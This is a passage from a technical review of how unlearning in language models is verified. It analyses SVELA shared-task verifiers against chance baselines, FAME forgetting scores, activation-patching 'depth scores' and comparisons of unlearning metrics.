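For the baseline, the model writes 40 tokens with greedy decoding. At each step the program averages the logits over the whole vocabulary, which gives 40 numbers per question, and a logistic regression maps these to a label. The averages can change even when the model's text does not. To label a person, the program takes a majority vote over the labels for the questions about them.

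Eraserhead, by Berta and Cerquitelli, also uses only logits but keeps more information about them. At each step it records the logits' average, spread, extremes and entropy, then takes the mean and maximum of each over the reply. It also keeps the baseline's sequence of averages. To classify a person, it first averages the resulting numbers over all of that person's questions. Berta and Cerquitelli tried several standard classifiers and kept the one with the best macro-F1 in cross-validation.

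Ita-Lib, the system by Yassine and colleagues, uses hidden states. It averages the last four layers, averages neighbouring values to shrink each vector from 2,048 values to 512, and then averages over the tokens of the question. A small neural network then predicts the label. Neighbouring values in a hidden state have no special relation, so the shrinking step may discard useful differences. The team entered only the task on whole people.

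MALTO, by Munis and colleagues, combines the attention measures and changes between layers described earlier with entropy and confidence computed from the logits. For each label, it uses gradients to estimate which attention heads matter most for that label's examples, and selects five per layer. Its classifier weights errors on each label in inverse proportion to how common the label is.

Saha (2026) built the winning system alone and describes it in *priyam_saha17 at SVELA*. Each question comes with an English instruction explaining the three labels. The system averages the last layer's hidden states over all tokens and compresses the result to 128 numbers for whole people or 200 for single facts. It adds the entropy of the model's output over the three labels, the gap between the top two logits, the three probabilities and the number of tokens. Saha calls this black-box access, but using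 hidden states makes it white-box in the sense used here.

### Scores and the level of guessing

The official score is macro-F1, averaged over the five unlearning methods. The last two rows are calculated reference points for verifiers that use no information from the model.

| System | What it reads | People, 1B | People, 3B | Facts, 1B | Facts, 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| priyam_saha17 | Last hidden layer, confidence | 0.343 | 0.356 | 0.335 | 0.334 |
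| MALTO | Attention, changes between layers, logits | 0.336 | 0.353 | 0.323 | 0.332 |
| Eraserhead | Logits | 0.318 | 0.328 | 0.288 | 0.284 |
| Ita-Lib | Last four hidden layers | 0.318 | 0.311 | – | – |
| Baseline | Average logits | 0.281 | 0.285 | 0.265 | 0.271 |
| Random labels in proportion to class shares | Nothing | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| "Retain" for every row | Nothing | 0.260 | 0.260 | 0.260 | 0.260 |

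The reference points follow from the published class shares, which are 64% retain, 16% forget and 20% never-used. Suppose a class makes up a share p of the rows and a verifier gives its label to a random share q of them. The label is right with probability p, so precision is p. The verifier finds a share q of the class, so recall is q. The F1 for the class is then

F1 = 2pq / (p + q)

If labels are assigned at random in proportion to each class's share (q = p), each class's F1 equals its share, and the average is (0.64 + 0.16 + 0.20)/3 = 0.333. No other way of assigning labels at random does better. Labelling everything "retain" gives an F1 of 1.28/1.64 = 0.78 for that class and zero for the others, or 0.26 on average.

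This assumes that the test set has the same shares of retain, forget and never-used rows as the published data. Saha's detailed results support the assumption, because the recall and accuracy figures for whole people fit a test set of 2,832 retain rows (64.1%), 720 forget rows (16.3%) and 864 never-used rows (19.6%).

Systems that read internals rank first and second, but their lead over guessing is tiny. On whole people and the 3B model, the winner is 0.023 above the best random labelling, which may be a faint signal. Luck would be unlikely to produce that lead if all 4,416 rows were independent, since random labelling would then vary with a standard deviation of about 0.007. The rows aren't independent, though, because many concern the same person and the five models were tested on the same people. On single facts, the winner's lead is 0.002 at most.

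The F1 for the forget class alone, again averaged over unlearning methods, was lower still:

| System | People, 1B | People, 3B | Facts, 1B | Facts, 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| priyam_saha17 | 0.172 | 0.177 | 0.150 | 0.152 |
| MALTO | 0.174 | 0.171 | 0.134 | 0.137 |
| Eraserhead | 0.084 | 0.127 | 0.037 | 0.026 |
| Ita-Lib | 0.083 | 0.064 | – | – |
| Baseline | 0.028 | 0.065 | 0.004 | 0.007 |

None of these averages exceeds 0.18, although MALTO reached 0.201 on a single 1B model with "I don't know" training. A program that labelled every row "forget" would score about 0.28 on this class.

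Labelling everything "retain" scores an F1 of 0.78 on the retain class, and no system beat that. The high retain F1 scores, mostly between 0.64 and 0.78, therefore don't support Savelli and colleagues' conclusion that preserved knowledge is comparatively easy to identify. The baseline had the highest retain F1 for whole people, at 0.77, but on the 1B models its accuracy was 62.4%, slightly below the 64% from labelling everything "retain".

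In Saha's results for the 1B models, the winning verifier's "retain" labels for whole people were right 64% of the time, exactly the share of retained rows in the test. Its "forget" labels were right 21% of the time, while forgotten rows made up 16% of the test. On the 3B models, its "forget" labels were right 23% of the time. These slightly better "forget" labels are the best sign in SVELA that any verifier detected something about unlearning, but they were still wrong more than three times out of four.

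### What the ranking owes to access

A verifier can raise its score from 0.26 to 0.333 just by labelling fewer rows "retain", without any information about the model. Most of the scores in the table fall within that range. The ranking seems to favour access to internals, but it could depend more on how the teams chose classifiers and handled rare labels than on whether their systems used outputs or internals.

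The results for single facts fit this explanation closely. On the 1B models, Eraserhead scored 0.761, 0.037 and 0.067 on the "retain", "forget" and "never-used" labels. Random labels would produce almost the same three scores if 94% of them were "retain", 2% "forget" and 4% "never-used". Eraserhead probably scored below MALTO on this task because it labelled nearly everything "retain". MALTO's weighting of rare labels counteracts this. A version of Eraserhead with the same weighting might have closed much of the gap.

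Saha won without weighting, so weighting is not necessary to do well. The ranking would be better evidence about access if each team had trained the same classifier, with the same weighting, on its own measurements.

Ita-Lib is the clearest case against a simple link between access to a model's internals and rank. It reads four hidden layers, yet it tied with Eraserhead on the 1B models and scored lower on the 3B models, 0.311 to 0.328. Its reported precision and recall on the 1B models imply that it labelled about 66% of rows "retain", 6% "forget" and 28% "never-used". Random labels in those proportions would score about 0.32, and Ita-Lib scored 0.318. Yassine and colleagues' lead over the baseline comes from labelling fewer rows "retain", yet they infer from it that analysing internal representations is necessary.

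By the same calculation, though, label proportions do not explain all of the winner's score. Random labels in the proportions it used for whole people on the 3B models would score 0.331, and it scored 0.356. However, the winner uses only the last hidden layer, so whatever it detected was in principle also available from the full logits. MALTO, which scored almost as well, does use earlier layers and attention.

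Eraserhead's scores also varied widely between models. On the 3B models, the standard deviation across the five unlearning methods was 0.044 for whole people, compared with 0.007 for the winner. Since the five scores averaged 0.328, that much spread means at least one was about 0.35 or higher. Logit statistics therefore came close to the winner's average on at least one unlearned model but did much worse on others.

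Testing MALTO's groups of measurements separately removes the differences between teams. On the 3B models, a classifier using only logits beat one using all the measurements for four of the five unlearning methods, both for whole people and for single facts. For whole people and "I don't know" training, the logits-only classifier scored 0.421, compared with 0.284 for the one using all the measurements. On the 1B models, the classifier using all the measurements did better for whole people, averaging 0.51 compared with 0.27 for logits alone.

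But those tests used only the small development split, and their figures are too noisy to settle the matter. The average of 0.51 fell to 0.336 in the official test, while the full classifier's score on the 3B models rose from 0.28 in development to 0.353. Two of the development tables also give different gradient difference scores for the same full classifier on the same models, 0.310 and 0.297. Munis and colleagues offer explanations for many of the patterns. They suggest, for example, that single facts are more likely to sit in specialised attention heads, but removing the head measurements changed the average score for single facts on the 3B models by less than 0.01.

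### How validation misled

Saha's system reached nearly perfect macro-F1 on whole people during development but 0.34 to 0.36 in the official test. Saha had split the labelled rows at random, so questions about the same person fell on both sides of the split. In the first task every question about a person has the same label, so a classifier can get the label right by recognising the name.

Names are much less useful to the classifier in the second task, because facts about one person can have different labels. Its development scores were lower there, rising slowly and then levelling off, as we would expect if it was recognising names. Saha instead attributes the difference to clearer traces when a model forgets a whole person. If that were the reason, the classifier should also have scored well on new people.

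MALTO's early tests also had this problem. Yassine and colleagues avoided it by keeping all of a person's questions in the same cross-validation fold. Readers who see a near-perfect score for a new verifier should therefore first check how its developers split the data.

The compression step may also have made forgetting harder to detect. For whole people, Saha kept 128 numbers, which preserve about 95% of the variation in the averaged hidden states. Most variation between questions in four languages presumably comes from the language, topic and name, so a trace of forgetting could easily lie in the discarded 5%.

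### Had the models forgotten?

The results on the forget class may be weak because the unlearning methods worked, and forgotten information looked like information the models had never seen. Yassine and colleagues favour this reading and write of "synthetic ignorance". The information could also have still been there, but the verifiers' measurements missed it.

A good verifier could average 0.67 whether unlearning had worked perfectly or failed completely, but its scores on each group of rows would differ. If unlearning had worked perfectly, the verifier could recognise retained rows but could not tell forgotten rows from never-used ones. Assigning those two labels at random in proportion to their shares would give scores of 1.00 on retain, 0.44 on forget and 0.56 on never-used. If unlearning had failed completely, the verifier could recognise never-used rows, but forgotten rows would look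 like retained ones. Guessing between those two labels in the same way would give 0.80 on retain, 0.20 on forget and 1.00 on never-used.

A verifier that could tell known facts from unknown ones should thus have scored around 0.67 in either case, but the best score in SVELA was 0.356. The systems had trouble separating retained rows from never-used ones. Unlearning wouldn't be expected to erase that difference, so successful unlearning can't be the main explanation for the low scores.

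The *FAME* results also suggest that most of the methods had not worked. Savelli and colleagues scored from 0 to 100 how closely each model's replies to forget-set questions matched the correct answers. SVELA's overview refers to *FAME* for details of its models, although the tested versions may not be identical.

| Model | People, 1B | People, 3B | Facts, 1B | Facts, 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 79.5 | 49.2 | 79.5 | 47.6 |
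| Retain-only | 29.2 | 29.2 | 31.3 | 29.6 |
| Fine-tuning | 81.7 | 43.3 | 85.5 | 39.5 |
| Gradient ascent | 34.7 | 49.7 | 4.5 | 47.7 |
| Gradient difference | 63.8 | 40.4 | 77.2 | 39.2 |
| KL minimization | 38.1 | 40.8 | 64.6 | 40.4 |
| "I don't know" training | 0.1 | 32.4 | 65.4 | 39.5 |

A retain-only model still scores about 30 because its answers repeat words from the questions. Most of the unlearned models score well above that. Fine-tuning made the 1B models slightly better at the facts they were supposed to forget. On the 1B model, gradient ascent came close to the retain-only score when the task was to forget whole people, but it also cut the score on retained people from 80.5 to 36.3, so it damaged the model generally.

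Savelli and colleagues had reduced the strength of gradient ascent to a tenth to keep models from breaking down, and at that strength it changed almost nothing in the larger 3B models. A verifier had almost no trace of unlearning to detect in them, yet the winning system got its highest forget F1 for whole people, 0.198, on the 3B model treated with gradient ascent. This is a reason to treat differences of a few hundredths in the forget scores as noise.

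*FAME* also includes a membership inference test on the forget sets. When the task was to forget whole people, the test scored 0.90 on the 3B model before unlearning and 0.85 to 0.90 after each of the five methods. On the retain-only model it scored 0.51, about the same as guessing. Traces of the forgotten people were evidently still detectable, at least by a test that presumably had access to the correct answers.

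The most striking case is the 1B model that had learned to answer "I don't know". It scored 0.1 for forgotten people, 92.3 for retained people and 19.7 for people it had never seen. The score for forgotten people is far below the retain-only score because the model refused to answer. When asked for Monica Hughes's date of birth, for example, it replied that it was "not well-versed in that subject". A program that searched the replies for refusals would probably have found most of the forgotten people, while wrongly flagging some of those the model had never seen. None of the four systems examined the wording of the replies. On this unlearning method and model size, the forget F1 was 0.201 for MALTO, 0.175 for the winner and 0.099 for Ita-Lib.

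SVELA's results are therefore better evidence about these particular measurements than about what a model's internals contain. The training sets were small, the people in the test were new, and the systems averaged heavily over tokens, layers or neighbouring numbers. Probes trained to produce a specific answer, like those in *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, measure something different, and nobody entered one.

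### Whole people and single facts

Every system entered in both tasks scored lower on single facts. The winning system scored 0.008 lower on the 1B models and 0.022 lower on the 3B models, and Eraserhead scored 0.030 and 0.044 lower.

Berta and Cerquitelli attribute the gap to pooling. If each question gives a weak signal of a person's status and the errors are independent, averaging 20 questions strengthens the signal relative to the noise by a factor of about 4.5, the square root of 20. A single fact has only one question. This explanation fits the results for Eraserhead, which averages over a person's questions and lost the most. It explains less about the winner and MALTO, whose papers describe no pooling step. It also makes the scores for whole people look worse, because pooling should have turned even a modest signal into a clear advantage.

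Pooling can also make results worse. If a classifier labels most questions "retain", a majority vote will label nearly every person "retain", because the few correct "forget" labels are outvoted. That may be part of why the baseline did so poorly on forgotten people.

Another cause is that some models forgot less. In the *FAME* table, three methods removed much less from the 1B model when the targets were single facts rather than people. The forget score was 65.4 for facts and 0.1 for people after "I don't know" training, 64.6 and 38.1 after KL minimization, and 77.2 and 63.8 after gradient difference. The training examples for a single fact conflict, because the model has to refuse or miss one question about Bartoli while answering others about her correctly. When a model forgets less, its "forget" and "retain" rows also differ less, which gives a verifier less to detect. SVELA can't separate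 this effect from the loss of pooling.

Many real deletion requests resemble the second task. An actor may want an old address removed but not a filmography. For such a request, a check that pools all of the model's information about the actor measures the wrong thing, since most of that information is supposed to stay.

### Labels and residual knowledge

SVELA's labels record what happened during training. They do not record what a model still knows. Three examples that Savelli and colleagues print from a model treated with KL minimization show how far the two can differ, although all three facts were in the forget set:

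- Asked for the film by José Carbonell Guardia that critics praised, the model gave the correct title and year, *Raíces Profundas* (2012). The retain-only model named a different film.
- Asked when Monica Hughes was born, it gave the right year, 1987, with the wrong month and day. The retain-only model answered 1984.
- Asked for Siegrun Hettner-Ritter's address, it gave the wrong street in Berlin, as did the retain-only model.

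A verifier in SVELA receives a perfect score for labelling all three "forget". Someone checking for residual knowledge would want to report a clear failure for the film, a possible partial failure for the birth date and nothing detected for the address.

The two goals can conflict. A model could get a high forget score because it refuses in a recognisable way, even though the refusals don't show what information it still contains. It could also get a low score because unlearning failed completely, which would leave the "forget" rows indistinguishable from the "retain" rows.

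Yassine and colleagues describe a tension in verification, where better unlearning leaves an auditor with a weaker signal. This is true of the three labels, because perfect unlearning makes "forget" and "never-used" impossible to tell apart. A measure of residual knowledge avoids the problem because it should be zero when unlearning is perfect, and the auditor can report that result.

To learn the three labels, each system also needed rows that the organisers had already marked as forgotten. Saha acknowledges that such labels may not exist outside a benchmark. Savelli and colleagues trained retain-only models for both sizes and both tasks, so researchers could measure residual knowledge about the same invented people.

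## Does intervening on hidden states work better than reading them?

A probe or a logit lens decodes a hidden state outside the model, so it doesn't show whether a model could use what the state contains. Activation patching tests this by putting the state back into a running model. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) describes the usual version, in which a researcher saves some of a model's internal values from one run, writes them over the corresponding values in a run on a different input, and observes how the output changes.

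To check unlearning, the researcher runs the same input through two models. In *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching*, published in May 2026, Lee, Kim and Jo put the unlearned model's hidden states into the original model, which still encodes the forgotten facts, and measure how much this reduces the original model's ability to give the right answer. They call the result the Unlearning Depth Score.

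### How the depth score works

The full test uses the original, unlearned and retain-only models. For the question about Carmen Montenegro's genre, it would go like this:

1. Feed the original model the question and the correct answer, and record the log-probability it gives each token of "historical fiction". The answer's opening words ("She writes mainly in the genre of") don't count, because any model can predict them.
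2. Run the retain-only model on the same text. Save its hidden states at one layer, at the positions from which the model predicts the counted tokens.
3. Run the original model again, overwrite its own states at those positions with the saved ones, and let its remaining layers finish the computation. Record how far the log-probability of the answer falls.
4. Do the same with the unlearned model's hidden states, then repeat everything for the other layers.

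If the answer has T counted tokens, s_t is the original model's log-probability for token t, and s_{t,ℓ} is the value after a patch at layer ℓ, the fall is

Δ_ℓ = (1/T) Σ_t (s_t − s_{t,ℓ})

Let R_ℓ be the fall with the retain-only model's states and U_ℓ the fall with the unlearned model's. R_ℓ measures how much the original model has at that layer that the retain-only model lacks. The layer ratio is

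r_ℓ = U_ℓ / R_ℓ

with negative values set to 0 and values above 1 set to 1. A ratio of 0 means the original model does as well with the unlearned model's state as with its own. A ratio of 1 means the state is at least as unhelpful as one from a model that never learned the fact. The score for the question is an average in which layers with a larger R_ℓ count for more:

depth score = Σ_ℓ R_ℓ r_ℓ / Σ_ℓ R_ℓ

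The sums include only layers where R_ℓ is above 0.05, since dividing by a tiny number would produce noise. About 11 of Llama-3.2-1B's 16 layers qualify for a typical question. Six of the 400 questions in TOFU's largest forget set have no qualifying layer and are excluded. The model's overall score is the mean over the remaining questions.

### The "historical fiction" example

Lee and colleagues report figures for one question whose answer is "historical fiction". The unlearned model had been trained with a form of "I don't know" training that rewards the refusal and penalises the true answer. They scored it with both patching and the logit lens, using the same ratio and weighted average. For the lens, the "fall" is the drop in log-probability when the original model's output matrix decodes another model's hidden state instead of the original model's own.

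| Layer | Retain-only, lens | Retain-only, patching | Unlearned, lens | Unlearned, patching | Ratio, lens | Ratio, patching |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.375 | – | 0.250 | – | 0.667 | – |
| 7 | 0.312 | 0.053 | 0.812 | −0.059 | 1.000 | 0.000 |
| 9 | 1.375 | 0.346 | 1.375 | 0.039 | 1.000 | 0.113 |
| 11 | 1.250 | 0.838 | 2.062 | 0.088 | 1.000 | 0.105 |
| 13 | 0.926 | 1.299 | 2.465 | 0.299 | 1.000 | 0.230 |
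| 15 | 1.713 | 1.713 | 0.436 | 0.436 | 0.254 | 0.254 |

The published scores mean that the fact is about four-fifths erased when measured with the lens (0.801) and about one-fifth erased when measured with patching (0.209). The rows above give 0.764 and 0.203 because the printed figures leave out the even-numbered layers.

The disagreement is clear at layer 11. Replacing the original model's state there with the retain-only model's state lowers the average probability of the answer's tokens to about 43% of its usual value. Using the unlearned model's state lowers it only to 92%, so the original model can still finish the answer from that state, even though the lens detects almost nothing in it.

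The lens figures also suggest that something other than erasure happened. At layers 7, 11 and 13, the unlearned model's state decodes worse than the state of a model that never learned the fact. Missing knowledge alone wouldn't cause that, but a shift in how the model represents things could. Capping the ratios at 1 hides this difference. The two methods have to agree at layer 15, the last layer, because only the output stage follows it, and the lens uses that same stage.

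Lee and colleagues explain that the original model's remaining layers can process and realign a distorted state, while a single output matrix can't. That seems right for this example, but the remaining layers are also a fixed decoder. In the earlier toy model, unlearning rotated Montenegro's state until it matched the old state of a romance author. Given the rotated state, the original model would output "romance", so patching would suggest that the genre had been erased even though a simple probe could still find it.

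A low depth score is therefore much stronger evidence than a high one. A low score means the original model can finish the answer from the unlearned model's states, so those states contain something useful. With a high score, the information may be gone, or the states may have become unreadable to the original model. Unreadable states are an obvious concern with RMU, which pushes hidden states towards a random vector. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) gives tentative evidence of a related problem with ordinary patching, where some ways of corrupting a run push the model outside its normal behaviour and may make the conclusions unreliable. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that a score of 1 can't show whether unlearning has made a model match the retain-only one or pushed it well past that point.

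### The original model's own contribution

Low scores are open to a different objection, because the original model already knows the answer and may be supplying the fact itself. In *TULIP*, Kim, Shen and colleagues (2026) raise this objection to earlier patching studies and avoid the problem by patching in the other direction, from the original model into a retain-only one.

The researchers used Llama-3.1-8B and a forget set of 5% of TOFU's fictional authors. At each step of an answer, they replaced one vector in the retain-only model, the hidden state at the final position. Without the patch, the retain-only model predicted 61% of the forget-set tokens correctly, presumably because many of them are ordinary words. With the patch, accuracy reached 100%. The retain-only model had never seen the facts, so they must have come from the patched vector. The patch worked reliably only from a certain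 layer onward, and that layer varied widely between tokens, which is a good reason to test many layers, as the depth score does.

The objection applies to the depth score because the score replaces hidden states only where the model predicts the answer. The original model's states for the name "Carmen Montenegro" stay in place, so later attention layers can retrieve the genre from them again. This is probably why patches in the early layers have so little effect. The retain-only baseline corrects for much of this problem, since the original model can retrieve the fact in the same way under both patches.

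A subtler bias is still possible. An unlearned model is the original plus some extra training, so its states may suit the original's later layers better than those of a retain-only model trained separately. If so, R_ℓ would be too large and the depth score too low, and the test would exaggerate how much knowledge remains.

In one of their checks, Lee and colleagues scored models trained on different shares of the forget set as if they were unlearned models. They ran this check for another purpose, but it helps here.

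| Share of the forget set never seen | 1B | 3B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% (original model) | 0.002 | 0.008 | 0.000 |
| 10% | 0.153 | 0.151 | 0.101 |
| 50% | 0.496 | 0.482 | 0.455 |
| 100% (retain-only model) | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The last row is 1 by definition. The 10% row is more informative because its model also came from a separate training run. If a poor fit between separately trained models were a large part of R_ℓ, the scores in this row should be well above 0.10. They exceed it by about 0.05 for the two smaller models and not at all for the 8B model, so the bias looks small.

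An auditor could remove the doubt by combining the two designs and putting the unlearned model's states into the retain-only model. Any accuracy above what the retain-only model achieves alone would have to come from the unlearned model.

### Twenty measures compared

Lee and colleagues then compared the depth score with 19 other measures on Llama-3.2-1B. They took the design from Dorna and colleagues, whose *OpenUnlearning* tested 12 output scores. They added four membership scores rescaled against a retain-only model and three internal measures besides their own.

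Faithfulness is again the AUC for distinguishing 30 models trained with the forget-set facts from 30 trained without them. Some of the first 30 were trained on paraphrases of the facts or on Wikipedia-style biographies containing them. Some of the other 30 were trained on wrong answers to the same questions or on biographies of real celebrities.

The robustness evaluation uses 150 unlearned models, produced by eight methods with varied settings. As in *OpenUnlearning*, the two tests are 4-bit quantization and one epoch of retraining on the forget set.

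One of the added internal measures, Fisher information, describes how strongly a model's predictions on a text depend on each weight:

F_i = average of (∂ log p / ∂θ_i)²

where θ_i is a weight and p is the probability of the text. A model that has learned a text well usually has small gradients on it, so the retain-only model should have higher values on the forget set than the original. Lee and colleagues pick the 0.1% of weights in each layer where this difference is largest, then measure how far the unlearned model has moved from the original's average towards the retain-only model's.

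| Measure | What it uses | Faithfulness | Quantization | Relearning | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depth score | Patched hidden states | 0.971 | 0.968 | 0.900 | 0.951 |
| Truth ratio | Output probabilities | 0.947 | 0.996 | 0.234 | 0.542 |
| Logit lens | Hidden states | 0.927 | 0.959 | 0.812 | 0.902 |
| Min-K | Output probabilities | 0.907 | 0.923 | 0.532 | 0.774 |
| Extraction strength | Greedy continuations | 0.891 | 0.970 | 0.770 | 0.875 |
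| ROUGE | Text | 0.722 | 0.934 | 0.203 | 0.456 |
| Fisher information | Gradients | 0.712 | 0.583 | 0.946 | 0.716 |
| CKA | Hidden states | 0.648 | 0.997 | 0.013 | 0.051 |

The overall score combines faithfulness and robustness with harmonic means, which stay low if any part is low. The truth ratio therefore scores 0.542 overall, despite having the second-best faithfulness of the 20 measures.

The most direct evidence comes from comparing patching with the logit lens. Both use the same three models, weighting and 0.05 threshold, and they differ only in whether the original model's remaining layers process the state before the output stage decodes it. Patching did better on faithfulness and on both robustness tests. Of the 900 possible pairs between the two groups of 30 models, patching put about 26 in the wrong order and the logit lens about 66.

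Patching's lead over the truth ratio in faithfulness is less secure. The truth ratio, which needs only output probabilities, got about 48 pairs wrong. If the 60 models were independent, the standard error on an AUC of this size would be about 0.03, more than the 0.024 difference between the two methods. And the models aren't independent, since they come from six training mixtures, each run at five learning rates and saved at two points. Patching has a clearer advantage in relearning, where it scores 0.900 and the truth ratio scores 0.234.

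Access to a model's internals doesn't guarantee a good measure. All 16 output measures in the comparison had higher faithfulness than CKA, and 15 had higher faithfulness than Fisher information. Ten of the 16 also scored higher than Fisher information overall. Extraction strength, which requires only the ability to start the model's reply, is a better test than Fisher information, which requires computing gradients for every weight.

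Patching and the lens probably work better than CKA and Fisher information because they measure the log-probability of a specific answer, as several of the better output measures also do. CKA compares how two models arrange a whole set of questions. Fisher information depends on gradients, which Lee and colleagues argue reflect the path training took more than the knowledge stored in the model. Using 0.01% or 1% of the weights for Fisher information instead of 0.1% made almost no difference.

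Internal and output measures can also disagree about the same model. UNDIAL, an unlearning method, trains the model to copy the original's predictions with the correct token's logit lowered. Its best configuration had a depth score of 0.871, the highest among the eight methods' best configurations, so an auditor who used only that score would have rated it the most thoroughly unlearned. But it scored only 0.091 on the combined membership measure, where 1 means that its outputs match those of the retain-only model, which never saw the data.

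Averaging the two kinds of evidence affected the choice of settings more than the ranking of methods. When Lee and colleagues added the depth score to a ranking of the eight methods, only NPO and its variant SimNPO moved, swapping second and third place. When they included the depth score in choosing NPO's configuration, they selected a higher learning rate, and the depth score rose by 0.199.

### What the faithfulness test leaves out

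As in *OpenUnlearning*, the faithfulness test included no unlearned models among its 60. Unlearning caused the representational shifts that made the lens give a wrong result in the "historical fiction" example, so the test may understate patching's advantage. It could equally miss ways patching fails.

Lee and colleagues suggest a depth score of 0.77, which best separates the two groups, as a threshold for calling a model erased. Of the eight best configurations just mentioned, only those of UNDIAL and AltPO, which trains the model to give plausible alternative answers, would pass. The same concern applies to this threshold, because it comes from models that differ in what they learned, and an unlearned model could exceed it by having states that the original can't interpret.

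The robustness test uses only unlearned models that are still usable and that already pass the measure being tested. This makes sense for an auditor who wants to know how much to trust a pass. But it means a strict measure is tested only on the most heavily altered models, while a lenient one is tested on many that barely changed. Some of the difference in relearning scores may come from this selection.

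### Changes from the OpenUnlearning comparison

Dorna and colleagues penalised a measure only when quantization raised it, or when relearning raised it faster in the unlearned model than in the retain-only one. Lee and colleagues penalise changes in both directions. For a measure that goes from m to m′ after quantization, their mark is

Q = 1 − |m′ − m| / (|m′| + |m|)

The relearning mark has the same form, with the changes in the unlearned and retain-only models in place of m′ and m. Some invented cases show the effect:

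| What happens | Old mark | New mark |
|---|---|---|
| Quantization raises the measure from 0.20 to 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| Quantization lowers it from 0.40 to 0.20 | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| Relearning adds 0.30 in the unlearned model, 0.10 in the retain-only one | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| Relearning adds 0.05 in the unlearned model, 0.10 in the retain-only one | 1.00 | 0.67 |

The change is reasonable, because quantization can garble a model's writing and lower its ROUGE score without removing any knowledge, and the old formula gave a perfect score when that happened. But the new formula also penalizes rises less, and rises are more worrying because they suggest that the measure had missed something.

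Extraction strength was the best output measure in both comparisons, at 0.85 and 0.875 overall. Other scores changed considerably, with ROUGE on paraphrases falling from 0.72 to 0.21 and the truth ratio from 0.73 to 0.54. Min-K's quantization score rose from 0.48 to 0.92. The new formula can't fully explain that rise, because applied to the same results it could have raised an average of 0.48 to 0.65 at most. The choice of models must matter too. Dorna and colleagues quantized only models unlearned at a low learning rate, where quantization tends to undo the most unlearning, while Lee and colleagues list only the filters for usability and apparent forgetting.

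Even the faithfulness figures differ between two comparisons with the same design. ROUGE scored 0.79 in the earlier one and 0.72 in the later one, while exact memorization, the share of answer tokens a model predicts correctly, scored 0.90 and then 0.82. These gaps are larger than the one between patching and the truth ratio, so auditors shouldn't choose a measure based on a difference of two or three hundredths.

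The ranking may not carry over to other models either. *Open-MMUnlearning* ran the same kind of comparison on 13 measures with LLaVA-1.5-7B, which processes images and text. BLEU, another measure of word overlap, ranked first and ROUGE-L second, whereas ROUGE ranked seventeenth of 20 in the Llama-3.2-1B comparison.

### "I don't know" training and the form of the question

A depth score for each question can show whether a method works better on some facts than on others. Lee and colleagues did this for a model that had learned through plain fine-tuning to answer forget-set questions with "I don't know".

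| Kind of answer | Questions | Mean depth score |
|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | 21 | 0.624 |
| Person's name | 15 | 0.025 |
| Book or other title | 88 | 0.038 |
| Biographical detail | 75 | 0.049 |
| Description | 162 | 0.042 |
| All | 361 | 0.076 |

The average of 0.076 is misleading because the 21 yes-or-no questions contribute nearly half of it. On the other questions, the hidden states were almost as useful to the original model as its own. The refusals had changed what the model wrote and very little else.

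Lee and colleagues suggest that "I don't know" works as a kind of negation of "yes" or "no" and so changes deeper layers, but is unrelated in meaning to a name or a title. A simpler explanation is that, because of how they set up the test, the score of 0.624 may mostly reflect a different first word. For most questions, the checker gives the model the opening of the correct answer, such as "The author's full name is", and scores only what follows. By then the model is past the point where it would have refused. A yes-or-no answer has no such opening, so the scoring starts exactly where the model has learned to begin "I don't know". Scoring the first word of every answer, or putting a neutral opening before "yes" and "no", would help decide between the two explanations.

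In this example, every configuration of refusal fine-tuning scored close to zero on the rescaled membership measures, so they all looked equally bad. The depth score separated them, with values from 0.039 to 0.253, but these are all far below the suggested threshold, so the verdict would have been the same.

### Independent checks

Lee and colleagues designed the depth score, chose its settings and ran the comparison in which it performed best, all on TOFU and mainly on a 1-billion-parameter model. They tested some of their choices. Raising the threshold for R_ℓ from 0.05 to 0.10 reduced the average number of qualifying layers from 10.9 to 9.6. Patching a layer's full output had a larger effect than patching parts of it, and answer length had no consistent effect on the score.

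*Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (2026) includes a draft checklist for auditing patching results. The checks include having someone reproduce part of the results and repeating the test with other metrics, ways of corrupting the run, random seeds and sets of prompts. For the depth score, testing other prompts matters most. TOFU's answers are short and follow a few patterns, and Lee and colleagues had GPT-5.2 mark where the fact begins in each one. They note that this may not work for other kinds of data, and that they don't know how the score would extend to long passages or to answers that take several steps of reasoning. A method for making toxins is more like those longer or multi-step answers than like a TOFU answer such as an author's genre.

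Some outside evidence exists, though it also comes from tests on TOFU. *Measure, Don't Optimize* used the depth score as an independent check on a different internal measure, which decodes likely words from the middle layers. The rank correlation between the two was −0.72. A negative correlation was expected, because the depth score rises with erasure and the other measure rises with remaining knowledge. The same paper found that models with high depth scores recovered less when retrained.

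### Without a retain-only model

The full score uses the retain-only model only to compute R_ℓ, so a checker who doesn't have one can still patch the unlearned model's states into the original and average U_ℓ over all layers and questions. This average ranked the 150 unlearned models almost exactly as the full score did, with a rank correlation of 0.994. The two rankings differed by ten places or fewer for 145 of the models.

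That correlation doesn't show whether the ranking is right, since both versions rely on the same patches from the unlearned models. It does mean that a developer can compare several unlearning methods on one original model without a retain-only model. Judging a single unlearned model is harder without one. In the "historical fiction" example, a fall of 0.088 at layer 11 is small only because the retain-only model's states caused a fall of 0.838. Without the second number, nobody could tell whether 0.088 meant a tenth of full erasure or all of it.

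Both versions of the test run inside the original model, so anyone who wants to use patching to check a deletion has to keep a working copy of that model, which still contains the data.

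## Does what is found inside predict whether knowledge comes back?

Probes, lenses and patching describe an unlearned model at the time of the test. But many models are trained further, when a company adapts one to a new product or someone downloads the weights and fine-tunes them. If a deleted phone number comes back after a little training on other text, deleting it gave little protection.

Researchers judge other measures of forgetting by whether knowledge returns under further training. If a measure indicates that a model has forgotten some facts, but they return after a few training steps that couldn't have taught them, the facts were probably in the weights all along and the measure missed them. Dorna and colleagues use this reasoning in their relearning marks, but those marks don't show whether a score taken before the further training predicts how much knowledge will return.

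### Training on some facts and testing others

The crudest relearning test fine-tunes the model on the forget set itself. This restates the facts, so any model would learn them, and the checker has to judge whether the unlearned model learned them suspiciously fast. *BLADE* (2026), which introduces an unlearning method of the same name, includes one such test on TOFU, in which the combined scores of both BLADE and a rival method fell. The paper reports each drop relative only to the same model's score before retraining, which can't separate returning knowledge from newly taught facts.

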